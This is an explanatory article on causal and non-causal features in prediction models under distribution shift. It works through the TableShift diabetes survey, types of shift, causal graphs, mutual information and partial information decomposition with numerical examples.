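# Causal and non-causal features: how much each tells a model about its target, and what happens when the data change

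## Prediction when training and test data differ

A prediction model is a rule, fitted to past records, that estimates one fact about a case, called the target, from other facts, called features. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient will return within a month. Some features help cause the target, some result from it, and some are only correlated with it. The difference hardly matters when the model is used on the population that supplied its records, since any real association improves the estimates, but it may matter a good deal when the model is used elsewhere.

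Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, built such a case from the telephone health survey of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The target is whether a respondent reports a diabetes diagnosis. The features are answers about weight, smoking, diet, exercise, cholesterol, income, education and similar topics. They trained models on about 969,000 respondents who identified as White and non-Hispanic, then tested them on new respondents from the same group and on about 209,000 respondents from all other racial and ethnic groups. They chose this split because health studies have recruited mostly white participants, so a tool built on study data is often used on a different population. XGBoost, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, was correct for 87.7% of the new respondents from the same group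 and 83.2% of those from the other groups.

A domain is a population or setting with its own joint distribution of features and target; here the two groups of respondents are the two domains. In-domain accuracy is the share of correct answers on new cases from the training domain (87.7%), and out-of-domain accuracy is the share in the other domain (83.2%). The shift gap is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy, here −4.5 percentage points. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses the same definition. Both accuracies are measured on records not used in training, so the gap does not include the usual drop in accuracy from memorising training examples.

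Across the 15 tasks in TableShift, the accuracy gap for well-tuned tree models runs from −1.25 points, for predicting income in New England from data on other regions, to −34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools will answer the next exercise correctly. These figures overstate the typical drop because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a gap, and where there was no obvious way to split the data, they searched for the split with the largest gap. Their sepsis data showed no gap between hospitals, so they divided the patients by length of stay instead.

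Accuracy can also differ between two test sets because the target is more common in one of them. In the diabetes data, XGBoost's accuracy falls from 87.7% on the first test set to 83.2% on the second, a drop of 4.5 points. In the first set 12.7% of people report a diagnosis, against 17.4% in the second, so a rule that ignores every feature and always answers "no" would score 87.3% and 82.6%, a drop of 4.7 points. XGBoost beats this rule by 0.4 points on the first set and 0.6 points on the second. The higher rate of diabetes in the second set is enough to explain XGBoost's drop, so the drop is no evidence that the survey answers have become less informative about diabetes.

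### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the features and Y for the target. The target given the features, P(Y | X), is a distribution and not a single value, because two people can give identical answers while only one of them has diabetes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats labels this way for the same reason: unrecorded causes and wrong labels are common in practice. The joint distribution splits in two ways,

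P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and each kind of shift alters one of these pieces. The strict definitions, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out, also hold another piece fixed.

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common the feature values are, P(X) | The target given the features | A vision model learns from daytime photographs and then works at night |
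| Label shift | How common the target is, P(Y) | The features given the target | A disease spreads, but its symptoms stay as they were |
| Concept shift | The target given the features | How common the feature values are | Two states set different rules for food stamps, so similar households differ in whether they receive them |

The daytime example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), and the food-stamp example from *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025). Gardner and colleagues expect real data to involve an unknown mixture of all three kinds of shift in almost every case. Like Reddy and colleagues, they use the names more loosely, calling any change in P(Y | X) concept shift, whatever else changes with it.

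Label shift usually causes concept shift in this looser sense. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If one person in ten has the disease, a person with the symptom has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If three in ten have it, that probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. The disease produces the symptom as often as before, but the 47% a model learned earlier is now much too low. This is easy to fix by adjusting one constant in the model, because a pure label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

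Medical researchers make roughly this sort of correction when they use a risk score in a new country. In *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026) applied five existing scores to Ghanaian, South African and Swedish adults. Most scores underestimated the risk by a wide margin. A Finnish one predicted, on average, 17% of the observed rate among the Ghanaians and 15% among the South Africans. Some underestimation was to be expected, because the scores were designed to predict diabetes, while the study counted dysglycaemia, which also includes the milder rise in blood sugar that precedes diabetes. Refitting two numbers per score, a constant and a factor that scales the effects of all the predictors together, removed the systematic error.

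The second number would be 1 if the predictors mattered as much as the original score assumed. For the Finnish score, it was 0.39 and 0.27 in the two African cohorts, so more than the base rate had changed, although the different outcome may also account for part of this. This kind of refit doesn't change the order in which a score ranks people, and the ranking was mediocre everywhere. *Validation of the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) in a Central‐European Population* likewise reports that the score separated future patients from others much less well in Hungary than in the cohort used to develop it, and gives the age distribution as a likely reason.

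It is harder to establish how often the relation between features and target changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that concept shift is widespread in tabular data because tables leave out variables that matter, whereas covariate shift dominates in photographs because people label the same object the same way in any picture. In *TableShift*, the change in base rate correlates with the size of the gap (0.71), while concept shift shows no clear relation to it. The(second) result deserves little weight because the measure of concept shift compares one fixed network's internal activations on the training and test features. It never uses the test labels, so it can hardly detect a change in P(Y | X). It also has a correlation of 0.99 with the measure of covariate shift.

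*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares XGBoost with TabPFN v2, a neural network for tabular data, and finds both less accurate on datasets with concept shift than on datasets with covariate shift. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty. Still, one would expect lower accuracy under concept shift, because it changes P(Y | X), which the models estimate.

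### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause, called the parent, to each of its direct effects, called its children. In the graph that Nastl and Hardt use for the diabetes survey, education is a parent of diabetes and hypertension is a child. The arrows may not form a loop. Obesity is hard to fit to this rule, because excess weight raises the risk of diabetes and treating diabetes with insulin can add weight.

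The graph matters for prediction because it implies which variables will be associated in the data. A parent and its child are normally associated, and so are two children of the same parent. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of income, which affects both diet and exercise. People who exercise little may also have less healthy diets, although neither habit causes the other. If income is the only link, the association disappears among people with the same income. Looking within levels of a variable in this way is called conditioning on it.

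Conditioning on a common effect, a variable with two parents, has the opposite effect, because parents that are unrelated in general may become related. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* imagines medical students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis in 10,000 patient charts, on the assumption that no link exists. Suppose that each disease affects one patient in ten, and that patients visit the rheumatology clinic if and only if they have at least one of the two. Then 100 patients have both diseases, 900 have only gout, 900 have only arthritis and 8,100 have neither. In the full set of charts, 10% of the arthritis patients have gout, and so do 10% of the rest. Suppose some students save time by reading only the clinic's 1,900 charts. Of the 1,000 arthritis patients there, 100 have gout. All 900 patients without arthritis have gout, since nothing else would have brought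 them to the clinic, so gout appears to protect against arthritis in these charts.

This has happened in real studies. Glymour recounts that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests went disproportionately to severe cases and to health workers, so in the resulting data health work seemed to protect people from severe illness.

*Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* counts both sample selection and regression on a variable as forms of conditioning. A prediction model that includes a common effect among its features does much the same. The induced association is a bias for a researcher who wants to know what causes what, but it is useful for prediction. For example, if a clinic patient does not have arthritis, one can predict gout with certainty. This prediction depends on who gets into the clinic, so it would be unreliable at a clinic with a different referral policy.

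Causal graphs also show which variables a shift affects directly. Reddy and colleagues represent the shift as an unrecorded variable whose distribution differs between domains. If this variable acts only on the features, and the features cause the target, then P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, which is covariate shift. If it acts only on the target, and the target causes the features, the result is label shift. If it acts on both, all the distributions can change at once.

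### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy can fail to show that a feature is useful. Suppose 12.7% of a population has diabetes, as in the first test set, and 22% has a feature that is associated with the disease. The risk of diabetes is 40% for people with the feature and 5% for everyone else. Knowing who has the feature is useful, but it doesn't improve accuracy, which stays at 87.3% because "no" is still the better guess in both groups.

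Information theory supplies a finer measure. The entropy of a target is the uncertainty about it before one has seen any features. For a yes-or-no target with probability p of "yes" it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The diabetes target has an entropy of 0.55 bits in the training domain and 0.67 bits in the other domain, so its value is more uncertain in the second.

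Now let someone toss a fair coin behind a screen, while a faulty lamp on the near side shows green for heads and red for tails and agrees with the coin 75% of the time. After a look at the lamp, the chance of a mismatch is 25%, whichever colour it shows. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy, H(Y | X) = H(0.25) = 0.811 bits. Mutual information is the average reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

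A lamp that is right three times out of four therefore supplies less than a fifth of the information about the target. The feature in the diabetes example carries 0.11 bits out of 0.55, also about a fifth, although it did not improve accuracy. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence, so it is zero only when the feature and target are independent. It does not show whether a feature is a cause of the target, since a parent and a child of the target can carry exactly the same number of bits.

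Reddy and colleagues use the same quantity to measure shifts. If E is the name of the domain, I(Y; E | X) is the information that E adds about the target once the features are known. It is zero when P(Y | X) is the same in every domain, so it measures concept shift in bits.

These quantities describe the data, not any particular model. A model can be scored in the same unit by its log loss, which is the average over all cases of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A person who ignores the lamp and always gives heads 50% has a log loss of 1 bit. Someone who gives 75% to the side the lamp indicates has a log loss of 0.811 bits, which equals the conditional entropy, and no use of the lamp can do better on average. Someone who trusts the lamp too much and gives that side 95% still guesses right 75% of the time, but has a log loss of 1.14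 bits, which is worse than ignoring the lamp.

Three questions apply to any prediction task: how much information about the target the causal and non-causal features each carry, how much of that information remains when the model moves to another domain, and which features a trained model actually uses. The third question arises because training rewards any way of reaching a low loss on the training data, including the unintended ways that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls shortcuts.

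## Which features count as causal

A feature causes the target if changing the feature, while intervening on nothing else, would change the distribution of the target. The notation do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x, rather than X happening to take that value. X causes Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) differs between at least two values of x. The ordinary conditional distribution P(Y | X = x) can differ between values of x even when X does not cause Y. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) gives the example of a barometer, which predicts the weather very well even though moving its needle does not affect the weather.

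Nobody has run experiments on most of the features in a typical dataset, so people have to judge which ones are causal. Nastl and Hardt did so for 16 prediction tasks, relying on published research and, for intensive-care data, on a medical practitioner. The table gives their criteria and their classification of the 25 features in the diabetes survey.

| Group | Criterion | Features in the diabetes task |
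|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | Affects the target, but the reverse is possible; or plausibly affects the target, without certainty | Income, body mass index (as a number and as a category), current smoking, fruit, vegetables, weekly alcohol, binge drinking, exercise, days of poor physical health, days of poor mental health, time since last check-up, care missed because of cost |
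| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, time since last cholesterol test, health insurance |
| Other | No clear causal link to the target | State, survey year |

Nastl and Hardt also count every causal feature as arguably causal, so the arguably causal set has 17 features. The features in the last row may still help predict the target, because a common cause or the way cases were selected can make them associated with it.

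The two smoking questions are similar, but diabetes can affect the answer to only one of them. A diagnosis may persuade someone to give up cigarettes, which changes the answer to "do you smoke now?" but not whether they have ever smoked at least a hundred. Diabetes is also unlikely to affect education, because most people finish it long before they could develop type 2 diabetes. Diet can be both a cause and an effect, because eating badly raises the risk and a diagnosis gives people a reason to eat better. These two influences pull the association in opposite directions, so a survey taken at one moment could show little connection between vegetables and diabetes even if vegetables protect against it.

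A feature's group depends on the target. Nastl and Hardt classify state of residence as causal for receiving food stamps, arguably causal for income (people move to where the jobs are) and "other" for diabetes. They classify marital status as causal for diabetes, arguably causal for unemployment and "other" for income.

### Is high blood pressure only an effect?

High blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt class as anti-causal, probably contributes to diabetes as well as resulting from it, so by their own criteria it belongs with the arguably causal features. *Blood pressure lowering and risk of new-onset type 2 diabetes* (Nazarzadeh, Bidel and colleagues, 2021) pooled 19 randomised trials with about 146,000 participants, none of whom had known diabetes at the start. Over a median of four and a half years, 9,883 of them developed it. Lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut the risk by 11%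 (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). A comparison based on genetic variants that lower blood pressure gave a reduction of 12%.

The effect also depends on which drug is used to lower blood pressure. Compared with placebo, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin II receptor blockers reduced new cases of diabetes by 16%. Thiazide diuretics raised them by 20% and beta blockers by 48%, though the beta-blocker figure comes entirely from indirect comparisons between trials. Nazarzadeh and colleagues attribute these differences to effects of the drugs other than lowering blood pressure. The survey records a diagnosis of high blood pressure, which usually leads to treatment, so this feature's effect on diabetes risk may depend on which drugs local doctors prescribe.

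### Hard cases

**Influence in both directions.** Obesity and diabetes can each affect the other. Treating weight at different ages as separate variables removes this loop, since weight at 40 affects diabetes at 50, which affects weight at 55. But the survey records only one weight per person, reported at the interview, which for people with diabetes comes after the diagnosis. The weight column therefore mixes cause and effect, and labeling it causal or non-causal cannot separate them. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) studies graphs with both loops and unrecorded variables. In some of these graphs, no set of predictors has the same relation to the target in every environment.

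**Weeks worked.** Someone who worked few weeks in the past year is more likely to be unemployed now. US spells of unemployment last 15 to 25 weeks on average, so a current spell has often already reduced the count. Nastl and Hardt therefore call weeks worked anti-causal for unemployment. For income they call it arguably causal, since people who work more weeks earn more, though people with money from elsewhere may choose to work less. A related column records whether the person worked last week. Not having worked in the survey's reference week is part of the official definition of unemployment, so this column records part of the target itself, not a cause or effect of it.

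**Sex.** Nastl and Hardt count sex as a cause of diabetes, partly because pregnancy can reveal existing metabolic problems, and they acknowledge that others would object. The objection comes from a slogan of the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, "no causation without manipulation". If nobody can describe an experiment that changes a person's sex and nothing else, then P(Y | do(sex)) has no clear meaning. According to *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), economists often respond by studying something they can change. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the names on job applications to measure the effect of perceived race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes Sen and Wasow's proposal to treat race as a bundle of separate components, some of which could be changed. Judea Pearl, who developed the do notation, rejects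 the objection because he thinks a variable can be a cause whether or not anyone can change it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a different objection, which would hold even if the experiment were possible. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning one can change each mechanism without disturbing the others. In the standard example, Berkeley's graduate programmes in the 1970s admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many such supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in that society, so there is no separate trait for the arrow to start from. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*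 (2025) uses colour to illustrate the problem: nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade, because a shade of red is a way of being red.

The dispute over whether sex is a cause matters for what to expect in a new domain. If the sex column represents a social position, its relation to income will vary between societies, whether or not one calls it a cause. The dispute does not make sex a worse predictor, and diabetes does not change anyone's sex.

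Some features are proxies for a cause of the target. For example, the software behind an online maths tutor estimates how bored each pupil is. Editing that estimate would not help anyone solve a problem, so strictly it is a merely associated feature. But real boredom does affect whether pupils solve problems, and Nastl and Hardt put the estimate with the arguably causal features. Vital signs in intensive care are proxies for the patient's condition, but doctors also use them to choose treatments, so a wrong reading could affect whether the patient survives.

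Poor measurement of a cause also makes other features look useful. Suppose that half the population has a poor diet, which raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 40%. Skipping breakfast has no effect on the disease, but 80% of people with a poor diet skip it, compared with 20% of everyone else. If a survey recorded diet perfectly, knowing who skips breakfast would not improve predictions of the disease. But if the survey records diet correctly only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to breakfast, then among people recorded as having a poor diet, the risk is 38% for those who skip breakfast and 25% for those who do not. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) derives the same effect for linear models, where noise in the causal features gives the non-causal ones a nonzero weight that would be zero with exact measurements.

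### Causal, stable and core

A feature is causal if changing it would change the target. It is stable if P(Y | X) is the same in all the domains under consideration, and core rather than spurious if the model's designers want the model to use it. A feature can have any one of these properties without the others, though people often use "causal" as if it also meant "reliable elsewhere" and "relevant to the task".

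The effect of a cause can vary from one setting to another. Nastl and Hardt cite research suggesting that smaller classes improve results in Tennessee but do much less in California.

Conversely, a symptom can have a stable relation to a disease. Suppose an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 40%, and the disease produces a symptom in 80% of patients, against 10% of healthy people. In one region 20% of people have had the exposure, and in another 60% have. Among people with the symptom, 60% are ill in the first region and 76% in the second, so the relation is unstable when the symptom is the only feature. Adding the exposure to the model removes this difference between regions. In both, 84% of exposed people with the symptom are ill, as are 47% of unexposed people with the symptom. Whether a feature is stable therefore depends on which other features the model includes.

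*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) starts from the Markov blanket, which consists of the target's parents, its children and the children's other parents. Given these, no other feature adds information about the target within a single domain. The method then divides the Markov blanket into the stable blanket and an unstable remainder. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) excludes the children that the change of domain acts on directly, and everything downstream of those children. The symptom above stays in, because the disease produces it at the same rate in both regions. It would be excluded if doctors in the second region checked for it less carefully.

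Core features need not be causes either. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a model that predicts a film reviewer's star rating from the text of the review. They treat the rating as a cause of the text, so words of praise are anti-causal features, but the model should still use them. In their other example, the model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, and the extra detail helps readers, so enthusiasm does affect helpfulness. A designer may still not want the prediction to change when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which dependences are spurious. They also note that a model made to ignore sentiment may lose information that would be useful in every domain, so a stable feature can count as spurious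 too. A core feature can also be unstable, for instance if detail matters more to people who buy books than to people who buy shoes.

Researchers who study shortcuts have not agreed on one of these meanings. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can overturn. A stable symptom is a shortcut by the second definition but not by the first.

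Li and colleagues define a core feature more strictly than any of these. Two inputs must have the same value of the feature if and only if they have the same label. No column of the diabetes survey could meet this definition, because people with identical answers can differ in their diagnosis. It suits artificial tasks such as Colored-MNIST, where a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit, drawn in red or green, is below 5. They define a shortcut relative to a core feature and a particular trained model. A model that uses only colour gives different answers for a red 3 and a green 3, and the same answer for a red 3 and a red 8. Their measure of shortcut bias combines these two kinds of error. It is 1 for this model and 0 for a model that uses only the digit.

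### Causes inside an image

A table's columns are already defined, but someone has to construct an image's features from its pixels before sorting them into causal and non-causal. Chalupka and colleagues define causal features for cases where the target is a response to the image, such as a person's behaviour or the firing of a neuron. They assume the response comes after the image, which rules out anti-causal features.

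In the paper's main example, two hidden coins determine what an image contains. If the first coin lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it has a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar makes a response more likely. So does heads on the first coin, but through a separate effect that doesn't depend on the image. Suppose the probability of a response is 10% with neither bar, 40% with only a vertical bar, 60% with only a horizontal bar and 90% with both. Both bars then predict the response. But if an experimenter draws the bars, they no longer depend on the coins. The probability is then 75% with a horizontal bar and 25% without one, whether or not there is a vertical bar.

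Chalupka and colleagues generalise this by grouping the images in two ways. The observational partition puts two images together if the response is equally likely after seeing either, which here gives four classes. The causal partition puts them together if the response is equally likely when an experimenter imposes either, which gives two. The visual cause is the variable that distinguishes the causal classes, here whether there is a horizontal bar. The variable they call the spurious correlate distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class, here whether there is a vertical bar. Together, the two variables contain all the information the image has about the response.

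Their main theorem states that, except in cases of exact numerical coincidence, each causal class is a union of observational classes. A researcher can therefore group the images by predicted probability and test only one image from each group, since the others in the group will have the same effect.

Chalupka and colleagues show that the visual cause, like the spurious correlate, can carry non-causal information about the response. Suppose an image is either all white or all black, and a hidden fair coin affects both the image and the response. The image is white 80% of the time after heads and 20% of the time after tails. The probability of a response is 10%, plus 30 points if the image is white, plus 50 points if the coin landed heads. People who see a white image then respond 80% of the time, and people who see a black one respond 20% of the time. If an experimenter picks the image, the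 figures are 65% and 35%, so only half of the original 60-point difference is due to the image.

The other half comes from the coin, and no second feature exists to account for it. White and black differ both in what they predict and in what they cause, so the two partitions are identical and the spurious correlate is a constant. The image carries 0.28 bits of information about the response when people only observe it, and 0.07 bits when the experimenter chooses between white and black at random. All 0.28 bits are carried by a variable that is correctly labelled causal.

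Ordinary tables have the same problem whenever a hidden confounder affects both a feature and the target. For example, the 25 diabetes features do not include age. Older people are more likely to be widowed and more likely to have diabetes, so the marital status column reflects both age and any effect that marriage has on health.

### Sorting by algorithm

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the data, without expert judgement about individual features. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the two variables are independent given some set of the others. Then it looks for common effects. If A and B are each linked to C but not to each other, and they are independent given some set that excludes C, then both arrows must point towards C. PC leaves many links without a direction, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit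 the data equally well. The FCI algorithm extends PC to allow for unrecorded variables and selection. Invariant causal prediction needs at least two training domains. It searches for sets of features such that the target, given those features, behaves the same in every domain, and keeps the features that all such sets share.

Nastl and Hardt ran all three algorithms, which returned no causes on most tasks. For diabetes, PC and FCI both returned high blood pressure as the only parent. The drug trials lend some support to high blood pressure being a direct cause, but none to its being the only one. For unemployment, PC selected occupation and, according to the results table, whether the person worked last week, though the paper's text says weeks worked. Invariant causal prediction also selected work in the last week, along with the person's relationship to the head of the household. A column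 that is part of the target's definition has a very strong association with the target that no other feature can explain away, so it looks just like a direct cause in the data.

The label "causal feature selection" also covers methods with a different aim. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) divides the methods meant for new domains mainly into those that search for invariance and those that search for a Markov blanket. A Markov blanket includes the target's direct effects as well as its direct causes, so a method that returns the whole blanket will select both.

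### What a wrong sorting does

Adding a feature to a group can never lower the group's mutual information with the target. Wrongly counting a symptom as a cause can therefore make the causal group look more informative than it is, and leaving out a real cause can make it look less informative. If Nastl and Hardt's strict set contains only true causes and their wider set contains every recorded true cause, the two sets give lower and upper bounds on the information in the recorded true causes. These bounds may be far apart, since the strict and wider sets have 4 and 17 features for diabetes, and 5 and 1,445 for deaths in hospital.

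Misclassifying a feature also distorts comparisons between domains. If high blood pressure is classified as anti-causal and its relation to diabetes differs between two populations, the difference will appear to come from the effects of diabetes, although some of it may come from a cause. When causes are measured with noise, some of their information is also attributed to other features, as in the breakfast example, where a harmless habit appears to matter because of its link to diet.

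Nastl and Hardt checked how much single mistakes in sorting the features matter by removing each causal feature in turn and by adding each excluded feature to the arguably causal set. Their conclusions about accuracy held, with one exception in the maths-tutor task. They still advise caution about reusing their sorting. These checks cannot detect the effect of a missing variable such as age, because every version of the sorting uses the same 25 columns.

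## Splitting the information in the training data between two groups of features

After sorting the features into groups, one can measure how many bits each group carries about the target in the training domain. Only the columns in the target's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and the children's other parents) matter for this, since the rest add nothing to them within a single domain:

I(Y; all features) = I(Y; Markov blanket).

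*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) illustrates this with a small graph for lung cancer. The parents are smoking and genetics, and the children are coughing and fatigue. The blanket also includes allergy, because allergy is another cause of coughing. Allergy alone doesn't help predict cancer, but a cough is a stronger sign of cancer in someone who has no allergy to explain it. The same effect linked gout to arthritis among the clinic's patients. Stained fingers would be outside the blanket. They are associated with cancer because smoking causes both, so they add no information about cancer to a record that already includes smoking.

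The target's Markov blanket includes its children, so a model restricted to causes usually loses some information in the training domain. The exception is when none of the features is an effect of the target. *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (Yang, Ghassami et al., 2020) gives the example of using earlier measurements to predict whether a hard drive will fail. The failure can't change those measurements, so under the usual assumptions the blanket contains only causes.

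One of those assumptions is causal sufficiency, which means that the data include every common cause of two or more variables. The diabetes survey violates it because age is missing. The other is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence. Faithfulness fails, for example, when the target is whether two fair coins land on different sides. Knowing how one coin landed leaves the chance at 50%, but knowing both determines the target. The search procedure of Yang and colleagues begins by discarding every feature that is independent of the target on its own, so it would permanently discard both coins.

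Many feature selection methods use no causal graph, but Yu and colleagues show that they also search for the Markov blanket, using rougher approximations. The simplest method ranks features by their individual mutual information with the target, so it would select several near-copies of one good feature and miss both coins.

### The order changes the split

Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records have a lung disease (Y). C records whether a patient has worked with dust, which helps cause the disease. S records whether staff used the portable scanner, which they mostly bring to patients who are too ill to walk. C agrees with Y for 75% of patients, and S agrees with Y for 85%. Dust work has no bearing on the choice of scanner among patients with the disease or among those without it, so C and S are independent given Y. S is a spurious feature, since another hospital may use its portable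 scanner differently.

C has the same accuracy as the faulty lamp, so it carries the same information:

I(Y; C) = 1 − H(0.25) = 0.189 bits
I(Y; S) = 1 − H(0.15) = 0.390 bits.

C and S agree for 67.5% of patients, and when they agree they are right 94.4% of the time. They disagree for the other 32.5%, and S is right in 65.4% of those cases. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.675 × H(0.056) + 0.325 × H(0.346) = 0.511 bits, so the two features together carry 0.489 bits. That is less than the sum of the 0.189 and 0.390 bits they carry separately, because their information partly overlaps.

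The chain rule divides the joint information into what one feature carries alone and what the other adds:

I(Y; C, S) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; S | C) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; C | S).

| Order | From C | From S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then S | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.489 |
| S, then C | 0.098 | 0.390 | 0.489 |

The second row seems to be off by 0.001 because of rounding. C supplies 39% of the total if we count it first and 20% if we count it last, and both figures are correct. The conditional terms measure how much the log loss rises if the hospital drops one group of features from an ideal model and keeps the other. The increase is 0.300 bits for dropping S and 0.098 bits for dropping C.

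As in the diabetes example, accuracy does not capture all of this information. The best rule using both features follows S whenever they disagree, so it is right 85% of the time, the same as S alone. But C lets the doctor distinguish patients for whom S is 94% reliable from those for whom it is 65% reliable.

One way to remove the dependence on order is to average over all orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does. C then gets (0.189 + 0.098) / 2 = 0.144 bits and S gets 0.345 bits. The shares add up to the total, but they depend on how many columns there are. If the hospital's table listed S twice, C would come after a copy of S in two orders out of three, and its share would fall to 0.129 bits. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Treating 25 features individually requires the information in 2²⁵, or about 34 million, subsets.

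A more serious drawback is that the average doesn't show how the features work together. Suppose two identical columns each determine the target, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each column gets a share of 0.5 bits, although either is enough on its own. The two coins above also get 0.5 bits each, although neither is any use without the other. *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) replaces the single importance score with three numbers per feature: its mutual information with the target, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant.

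### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition splits the joint information into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either feature, unique information (U) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from the two together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

I(Y; C) = R + U(C)
I(Y; S) = R + U(S)
I(Y; C, S) = R + U(C) + U(S) + Syn.

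Three equations are not enough to determine four unknowns, so the redundant part in the hospital example can be anything from 0.090 to 0.189 bits if no part may be negative. Choosing its value determines the other three parts. Any complete decomposition therefore needs one more definition, and researchers disagree about which to use.

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a widely used one in 2014. It considers every joint distribution Q that keeps the relation between C and Y and the relation between S and Y, while C and S may relate to each other in any way. The unique information in C is the least that C could add to S in any of these distributions:

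U(C) = min I_Q(Y; C | S), over all Q with Q(Y, C) = P(Y, C) and Q(Y, S) = P(Y, S).

*SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching definition of synergy, which is the actual joint information minus the lowest joint information under any such Q.

In the hospital example, we can find the minimum by reversing S at random for one patient in seven, regardless of Y. The result agrees with Y with probability 0.85 × 6/7 + 0.15 × 1/7 = 0.75, exactly as often as C does. So there is a permitted Q in which C is a noisy copy of S and adds nothing to it, and U(C) is 0. The equations then give 0.189 bits for the redundant part, 0.390 − 0.189 = 0.201 bits for the part unique to S, and the remaining 0.098 bits for the synergistic part.

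S is Blackwell sufficient for C if S can be randomly altered, without looking at Y, so that the result has the same relation to Y as C has. The statistician David Blackwell studied this kind of sufficiency in the 1950s. Under Bertschinger's definition, the unique information in C is zero exactly when S is Blackwell sufficient for C. A doctor who sees only S can then do at least as well as one who sees only C, whatever the treatments and their payoffs, as long as the payoffs depend only on the treatment and the disease. She can alter S at random and choose the treatment her colleague would choose on seeing the result.

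### Is zero the right answer for C?

C is useful even though it has no unique information, a term that suggests otherwise. Its errors are independent of those of S, so it helps in the way that a less experienced doctor's opinion can add to a better doctor's. This benefit, 0.098 bits, is classified as synergy under the definition.

The unique information U(C) is 0 both for the second opinion and for a C that really is a noisy copy of S. Its definition uses only the relation of each feature to the target, and those relations are the same in both cases. The synergy, however, is 0.098 bits for the second opinion and 0 for the copy. Whether a model can do without C depends on the sum of the unique and synergistic parts, which is I(Y; C | S) from the chain rule.

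Another approach defines synergy as the information the two features carry beyond what they would carry if their errors were independent given the target. In the hospital example the errors are independent, so there is no synergy by this definition.

| Part | Bertschinger's definition | Independent-error definition |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.189 | 0.090 |
| Unique to C | 0 | 0.098 |
| Unique to S | 0.201 | 0.300 |
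| Synergistic | 0.098 | 0 |

These are the two ends of the range the equations allow. The right-hand column fits the everyday meaning of "unique" better here. The left-hand column is correct for a narrower question, whether C would ever be better than S as the only source.

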